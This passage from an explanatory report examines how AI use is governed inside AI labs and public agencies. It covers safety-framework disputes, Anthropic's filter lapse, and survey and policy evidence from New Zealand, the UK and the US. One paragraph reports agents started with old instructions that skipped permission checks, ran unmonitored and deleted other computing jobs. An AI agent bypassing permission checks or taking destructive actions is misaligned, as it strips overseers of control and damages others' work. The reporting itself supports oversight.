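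The critics read the rule as requiring protections whenever a model is High, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only when the model is also autonomous. The models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days, so the protections would seem to apply under either reading, and Johnson asked where those protections were.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke its framework. Nobody outside the company had the test results or the authority to say what "of all severity levels" meant. The framework is voluntary, although EU law has required leading AI companies to have some such policy since August 2025. Companies can therefore meet that requirement with thresholds they write and interpret themselves.

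The framework still had some effect. OpenAI had specified when it would stop, so critics could quote that promise and ask why it had not.

### Eleven months without filters

In Anthropic's case, nobody disputed what the rule meant. Since May 2025 the company had deployed its most capable models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web and thezvi both reviewed the August risk report and put the scale of this gap at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

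The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the filters for this traffic and the logging that would have let someone notice. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said many of those vendors could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers.

After finding the mistake, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 were deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk.

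That conclusion depends on a model's ability to recognise harmful conversations, since people read fewer than 100 transcripts. The discovery also made Anthropic think other unknown lapses were more likely. In February it had rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It has since raised that rating to low. A confidential summary for California's regulators in February would presumably have left the lapse out too, because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

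The written policy stayed in place, but the setting determined what happened. This was not a case of normalisation of deviance, because nobody had looked at the missing filters and decided that they were acceptable.

The August report described similar failures. According to thezvi, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the new agents skip permission checks, and no monitoring covered them. Anthropic noticed only after an agent had deleted other computing jobs, apparently by accident. In another case, filters meant to keep certain unwanted transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models.

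Anthropic also had a case of ordinary unapproved AI use. In April 2026, after an outside tip, it found that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes controls the company was building to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Software would then enforce a rule that people otherwise have to remember.

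### An employer that is its own supplier

Unlike most people who use AI at work, employees of an AI company work with the people who build their tools, so an engineer who dislikes a default can ask for a different one or sometimes change it. The staff also know more than almost anyone about how the models fail. These advantages should help them develop sensible habits, and their preference for tasks that are easy to check suggests that they have. But their expertise did not help with the missing filters, because nobody was looking at the setting.

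Other differences make safe habits harder to develop. Lawyers can learn from another firm's invented citations because courts publish them, but AI companies seldom learn about each other's internal mistakes. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failures. An unreleased model also has no public users to find its faults. Competition adds pressure, because a company that automates its research first can pull further ahead, while strong security costs money and slows people down. Staff may therefore face the kind of constant pressure that shifted the norm in nearly every run of Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha's simulation.

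The view that tools and their suppliers make the rules fits the known failures best. A misapplied setting, a set of old instructions and a badly configured filter each created a de facto rule that no manager or team had chosen. This evidence is one-sided, though, because investigators can find a wrong setting months later, while an engineer who approved code without reading it may leave no sign. Companies may therefore report mostly the failures that are easy to trace.

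The work-group view explains everyday delegation better, since Anthropic's engineers had settled on similar tests for what to delegate before the company had any agreed best practices. But they could have arrived at the tests separately, because anyone who codes soon learns which tasks are easy to check. Managers decide which models staff can use and how much risk is acceptable, and they do not always agree. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides before the company raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low.

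AI companies write their frameworks largely for outsiders, and they can reinterpret or rewrite them when a model gets close to a limit. But the frameworks can also affect how the companies themselves behave. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports, which probably made it look harder for problems, and it then disclosed several that it could have kept quiet.

Outsiders still have little means of checking such reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review since April 2026 but had not done so by the August report. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did review one section, on misaligned models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though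 it made no redactions. The company has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms next time.

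## How AI use is governed inside governments

Governments want to know how AI companies use their own models, but they know little about how government staff use AI. Even before AI, junior officials made many of the decisions that affect people's lives, and senior officials rarely saw how they made them.

### Officials who make policy at their desks

The standard account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal with people directly and have wide discretion over the benefits or penalties those people receive. Their training teaches them to respond to each person's needs, but they have too many cases and too few resources to do so. They cope by inventing routines for handling people in batches. Lipsky argued that the officials' decisions, routines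 and improvised ways of coping "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

Some of the routines are fair and work well, while others lead to favouritism or stereotyping. Officials also tend to lower their expectations until they believe clients are getting the best service possible. Lipsky studied how unwritten rules affected the public, whereas Blau studied how they worked among federal agents. Lipsky noted that welfare agencies reduce the number of people who seek help, although their workers don't usually tell anyone not to apply. Researchers have to look at what the workers do all day to explain this.

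A hypothetical official decides applications for emergency housing grants. She handles 40 a week and refuses about half, and each refusal must come with a letter giving reasons.

1. She makes her decisions as before, but pastes her notes into a chatbot and asks it to write the letter. A letter now takes ten minutes instead of 30, which saves her nearly seven hours a week.
2. She saves a prompt that worked well and uses it for every refusal. It asks for a short, polite letter that gives the main reason.
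3. The grant rules let her reconsider a case of exceptional hardship. She used to mention this in her letters when she thought a family might qualify. The saved prompt leaves it out, so the letters do too.
4. Fewer families ask her to reconsider. Nobody decided to narrow the hardship exception, but fewer people now benefit from it.
5. Her manager notices that the backlog has gone and gives her 60 cases a week. To keep up, she starts pasting in applications before she has made up her mind, to see what the chatbot makes of them.

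The office's de facto rule on hardship now depends on the wording of one person's prompt, and colleagues who copy the prompt will follow it too. If she had included the hardship exception in the prompt, every family would have heard about it, including those she used to overlook when she was tired.

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". But the heavy caseloads he described are also a reason to use AI. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), public agencies are adopting language models to do more with less, as they did with earlier algorithmic tools.

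Some commentators think Lipsky's account is out of date because managers now control front-line staff through procedures, budgets and surveillance. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes this objection and replies that Lipsky had already challenged the idea that management could turn public services into a smooth-running machine. Chatbots may even give officials back some discretion, because a chatbot will write whatever an official asks for, while letters built from a fixed set of paragraphs can vary only a little.

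### What officials say about their own use

In New Zealand, most officials who use AI seem to have started without their employer telling them to. The Public Service Association, a union, published a survey of public and community service workers in April 2025. In *Worker involvement critical in developing AI for the good of Aotearoa* (2025), it reported that 45% of respondents used AI themselves. Of these users, 94% had done so on their own initiative and 12% had received training.

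The NZ Herald reported that the union surveyed 900 members and 58% said nobody had told them what they must not upload to public AI tools. Only 8% said their workplace had a process for raising suspected failures in AI decision-making. Among AI users who had received training, only 30% said it covered privacy. If the percentages apply as reported, that is about 15 of the roughly 405 AI users in the survey.

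People who use AI on their own initiative may still have approval. Some of the 94% may have had an official tool that their employer left them free to use or ignore. Union members who are interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer. In the government's 2025 census of public servants, the Public Service Commission found that 33% had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. The two surveys cover different groups, and the census does not show how people started using AI, but it is probably the better guide to how many public servants use it.

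The UK has a much larger survey with less detail about AI. The Civil Service People Survey collected 343,961 responses from 102 organisations between 23 September and 21 October 2025, as Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025*. The response rate was 59%, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The survey included two questions on AI for the first time. Of the respondents, 27% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 76% said it was likely to change how they did their job within five years. Neither question covered which tools people used or whether anybody had approved them.

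The share who saved an hour was 57% at the department responsible for science and technology, 22% at both the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. The organisations with low figures employ many street-level staff of the kind Lipsky described, so AI may so far have changed their work less than that of their colleagues in policy jobs. One reason is that many street-level staff spend the day in appointments. In Bowie (2026), *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, gave the example of staff who advise jobseekers face to face.

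However, AI is reaching some of these jobs through the paperwork. Bowie reports that probation officers in England and Wales used an official tool called Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026, saving over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. Officers' notes influence what later happens to the person on probation, so it matters how carefully officers correct the summaries, but the figures on hours saved do not measure this.

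*Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a report by the Fabian Society, a think tank, and the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, draws on a survey of 2,067 British civil servants and three focus groups with 30. Markson (2026) summarises it in *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*. Only 29% of respondents said their employer had consulted them about AI, and 66% wanted more say in how their organisation adopts it. Bowie describes the respondents as managers, so the share consulted may be lower still among junior staff.

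Nearly half of the respondents were at least moderately concerned about AI in their organisation, but only 3% gave an example of something that had gone wrong, while 56% gave hypothetical examples. The Fabian Society attributed the concerns to poor communication rather than widespread evidence of harm. That may be right, but managers might not hear of many errors in AI-assisted letters or notes. In New Zealand, few workplaces had a process for reporting them.

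In the United States, Gallup found that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports that 21% used it at least several times a week. Among private-sector employees, 41% used AI at least a few times a year and 25% at least several times a week. Gallup surveyed 22,368 employed adults between 30 October and 13 November, according to *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* in Becker's Hospital Review, which puts the share of all employees who used AI at 46%. An average of 43% and 41% cannot be 46%, so Gallup must have defined the groups differently, and small gaps between the sectors mean little.

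Makridis also reports that 37% of public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strong support from managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Like the Danish evidence on encouragement, this correlation does not establish cause. Use has probably grown since. By August 2026, 32% of all US employees used AI at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

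### What the written rules cover

In 2026 a survey of 30 UK government departments found that 63% had a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025. According to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, all of them used AI, up from 81%. But only 30% had told staff generally to use it for productivity or to improve services, up from 10%. The 2025 percentages do not fit a sample of 30, so the two surveys probably covered slightly different departments, which may explain some of the growth.

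New Zealand counts individual uses of AI in government. The latest total is 545 uses at 59 organisations, according to the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Only 167 of them were in operation, and many of the rest were still planned. The previous count was 272 uses at 70 organisations in 2025, and the one before that was 108 at 37, according to KPMG's *Addressing the AI gaps to foster trust in government*.

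The count includes only uses that an organisation knows about and reports. The housing official's saved prompt would probably be left out, even if it influenced a thousand letters a year. Decoupling therefore explains only part of the difference between the count and daily practice, because the count was never meant to list people's habits.

The US government has the most detailed rules of the three. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued the current ones in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Each agency must have a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses every year. OMB also told agencies to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI by the end of 2025.

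The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Since April 2026 agencies have had to test such AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. People affected by the decisions must have access to human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Some imaginary cases show how far this reaches:

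| Use of AI | How the federal rules seem to treat it |
|---|---|
| A model scores benefit claims and staff follow the score | High-impact |
| An official refuses a claim, then asks a chatbot to write the letter | Probably not high-impact, because the official had already decided |
| An official reads a chatbot's summary of the file and then decides | High-impact if the summary was a principal basis for the decision, which perhaps only the official knows |
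| A chatbot translates a legally binding decision letter | OMB presumes that it is high-impact |
| An assistant inside a word processor drafts the letter | Unclear, because OMB's definition of an "AI system" leaves out common products with AI inside them, such as word processors |
| An agency runs a small, short trial that its chief AI officer has approved | Exempt from the high-impact requirements, though the agency must follow them where practicable |

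The rules are clearest for systems that an agency sets up for a stated purpose and much less clear for general-purpose chatbots, because an official might use the same chatbot to fix a letter's grammar and to reach a decision. Agencies can waive requirements that would seriously obstruct critical operations, but they must publish a summary of each waiver.

Agencies vary in how well they follow the rules. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared several agencies' plans and found that the Department of Homeland Security had central review procedures, while a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its own. Some chief AI officers have expert staff, but others hold the post alongside unrelated duties. Langevin also cites a 2023 study of earlier federal rules, which found evidence that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the required actions. Nearly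 half of agencies had not published the required list of AI uses, although they demonstrably used machine learning.

### An exception for the head of the agency

Rules also lose force when the people in charge of them get exemptions. In January 2026, Politico revealed that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had used ChatGPT. CISA helps protect American government networks and belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which blocked the chatbot for most employees. In summer 2025, he had uploaded contracting documents that were marked "for official use only" but not classified, according to ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. The uploads set off automated security warnings, and officials held an internal review.

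CISA's spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that some other employees also had temporary exceptions. Hansen notes in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* that the agency said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, while Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August. If Politico was right, he may have used ChatGPT after his exception ended, but the agency did not say when it ended.

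Senator Grassley asked about the limits of the exception, the reasons for it, which documents Gottumukkala had uploaded, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. He also wrote that protecting sensitive information "starts at the top".

That remark assumes that staff copy their leaders, which is reasonable because people look to senior colleagues to learn which rules matter. A CISA employee who could not open ChatGPT might have concluded that the block had little to do with security if the head of a security agency was exempt from it. In Gouldner's terms, the ban would then look like a rule that one side imposes on the other. A more generous reading is that Gottumukkala asked for permission first, as the department would want others to do, but his example is useful only if ordinary employees have a realistic chance of getting the same answer.

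However, his conduct could not have influenced many people at the time, because few would have known about it. Most staff presumably heard about it from the news six months later, along with the review and the criticism from Congress. They might have concluded that they should be more careful with documents, or that they should use a personal phone. Both possibilities are guesses, because the press reports don't cover how CISA staff reacted or whether their use of AI changed.

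One British respondent to the Fabian Society survey described a more lasting version of this exception, complaining that only senior civil servants could use certain AI tools. Such a restriction may be sensible for a trial, but it means the people who write the rules don't have to work without the tool. Managers who have a good official chatbot may not realise why their staff use an unofficial one.

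### Duties that private employers do not have

Governments' legal and political duties make their staff's use of AI more visible when they use official tools. The same duties often give staff another reason to hide their use of other tools.

Records laws can preserve evidence of how officials use AI, but they can also discourage officials from admitting unapproved use. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which explains how agencies should decide whether prompts, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. If they do, agencies may destroy them only under a schedule that NARA has approved. A private firm can often delete its chatbot logs after a month, but an investigator might be able to read a federal official's prompts years later and discover when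 the hardship exception disappeared. An official who uses a personal account leaves no such record with the agency. That may break records law as well as the AI policy, which makes admitting it riskier.

This already happens in Britain, according to a senior official who has run AI programmes in several departments. Under the pseudonym David Black, he told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. This is one person's impression, and no survey has measured it. Departments chose Microsoft Copilot partly to keep sensitive material inside government systems, but it does not seem to have replaced public tools, as at the Australian utilities.

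Governments owe people reasons for many decisions. New Zealand's Official Information Act gives people a right to the reasons for decisions that affect them, and to see documents containing the internal rules behind those decisions. A saved prompt might count as such a document, but an unwritten habit of skimming a chatbot's drafts would not.

Dunlop points out that it is hard to trace how generative AI produced an answer, while ministers must be able to explain how officials reached a decision. A chatbot drafting a letter can also give a convincing reason that was not the official's real one, and the applicant then spends an appeal arguing against the wrong point.

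Appeals could expose bad habits in how officials use AI. Suppose an office sends 1,000 refusal letters a year, 50 of them give the wrong reason, and one person in ten appeals. About five of the errors would reach a reviewer, who might not know that a chatbot was involved. Lipsky explains that few people might complain because they cannot get the service elsewhere and risk annoying the officials they depend on. AI may also increase appeals, since Black expects companies to start offering automated help with benefit claims, as some already do with parking fines. If four in ten people appealed, about 20 of the 50 errors would reach a reviewer.

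Slow government procurement tends to push AI use out of sight, because staff can open a free chatbot while they wait. Jack Perschke, whose company sells AI systems to the public sector, told Bowie that departments can spend millions of pounds and several years getting one AI use to work. He has an interest in saying so, but Black also complained that every department has to negotiate its own contracts. Buying can also be so easy that no one examines the product properly. Bowie reports that Copilot came as part of the government's existing Office subscriptions, for a price increase of about 6%.

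Contracts give governments some power over suppliers. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to update their buying policies by 11 March 2026 so that contracts for language models require suppliers to follow its principles on truthful and politically neutral output. Agencies also had to give staff a way to report output that breaks those principles. Most New Zealand respondents had less than this, but the reporting channel is not designed for an official who notices that the chatbot keeps leaving out the hardship exception.

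Audits reveal the most when auditors read finished work. An auditor who checks an agency's list of AI uses will find only what the agency already knew. The Victorian child protection case is well documented because a regulator had the power to investigate and the department reviewed its past cases. Few private firms would have published something similar. Governments could learn much more about their de facto rules by taking a random sample of decision letters every year, comparing each with the case file, and privately asking the official who wrote it how they did so.

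Political turnover makes written rules less stable than the habits of career staff. The Trump administration's 2025 rules replaced those the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. According to Langevin, the earlier rules required agencies to tell the public in plain language about AI that affected rights or safety, and the new ones dropped that requirement. The contract rules on neutral output will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

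Leaders change too, and staff who expect the next one to change the rules have little reason to alter how they work for this one. By November 2026 CISA had another acting director, Nick Andersen, who was approaching the legal limit on his time in the post (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). The agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated one that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). In Britain, a participant in the Fabian Society's focus groups recalled that senior officials first told staff not to use AI. The message later changed, but nobody communicated the change clearly.

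Politics can also give officials a reason to hide how much AI helps them. Respondents to the 2025 New Zealand survey showed little concern that AI would replace them. By June 2026, during an election campaign, the PSA was disputing suggestions that AI could eliminate as many as 9,000 public-sector jobs, according to Waatea News' *PSA Challenges AI Job Cut Claims As Election Campaign Ramps Up*. An official who saves seven hours a week on letters might now hesitate to report the time saved to a manager or in a government survey.
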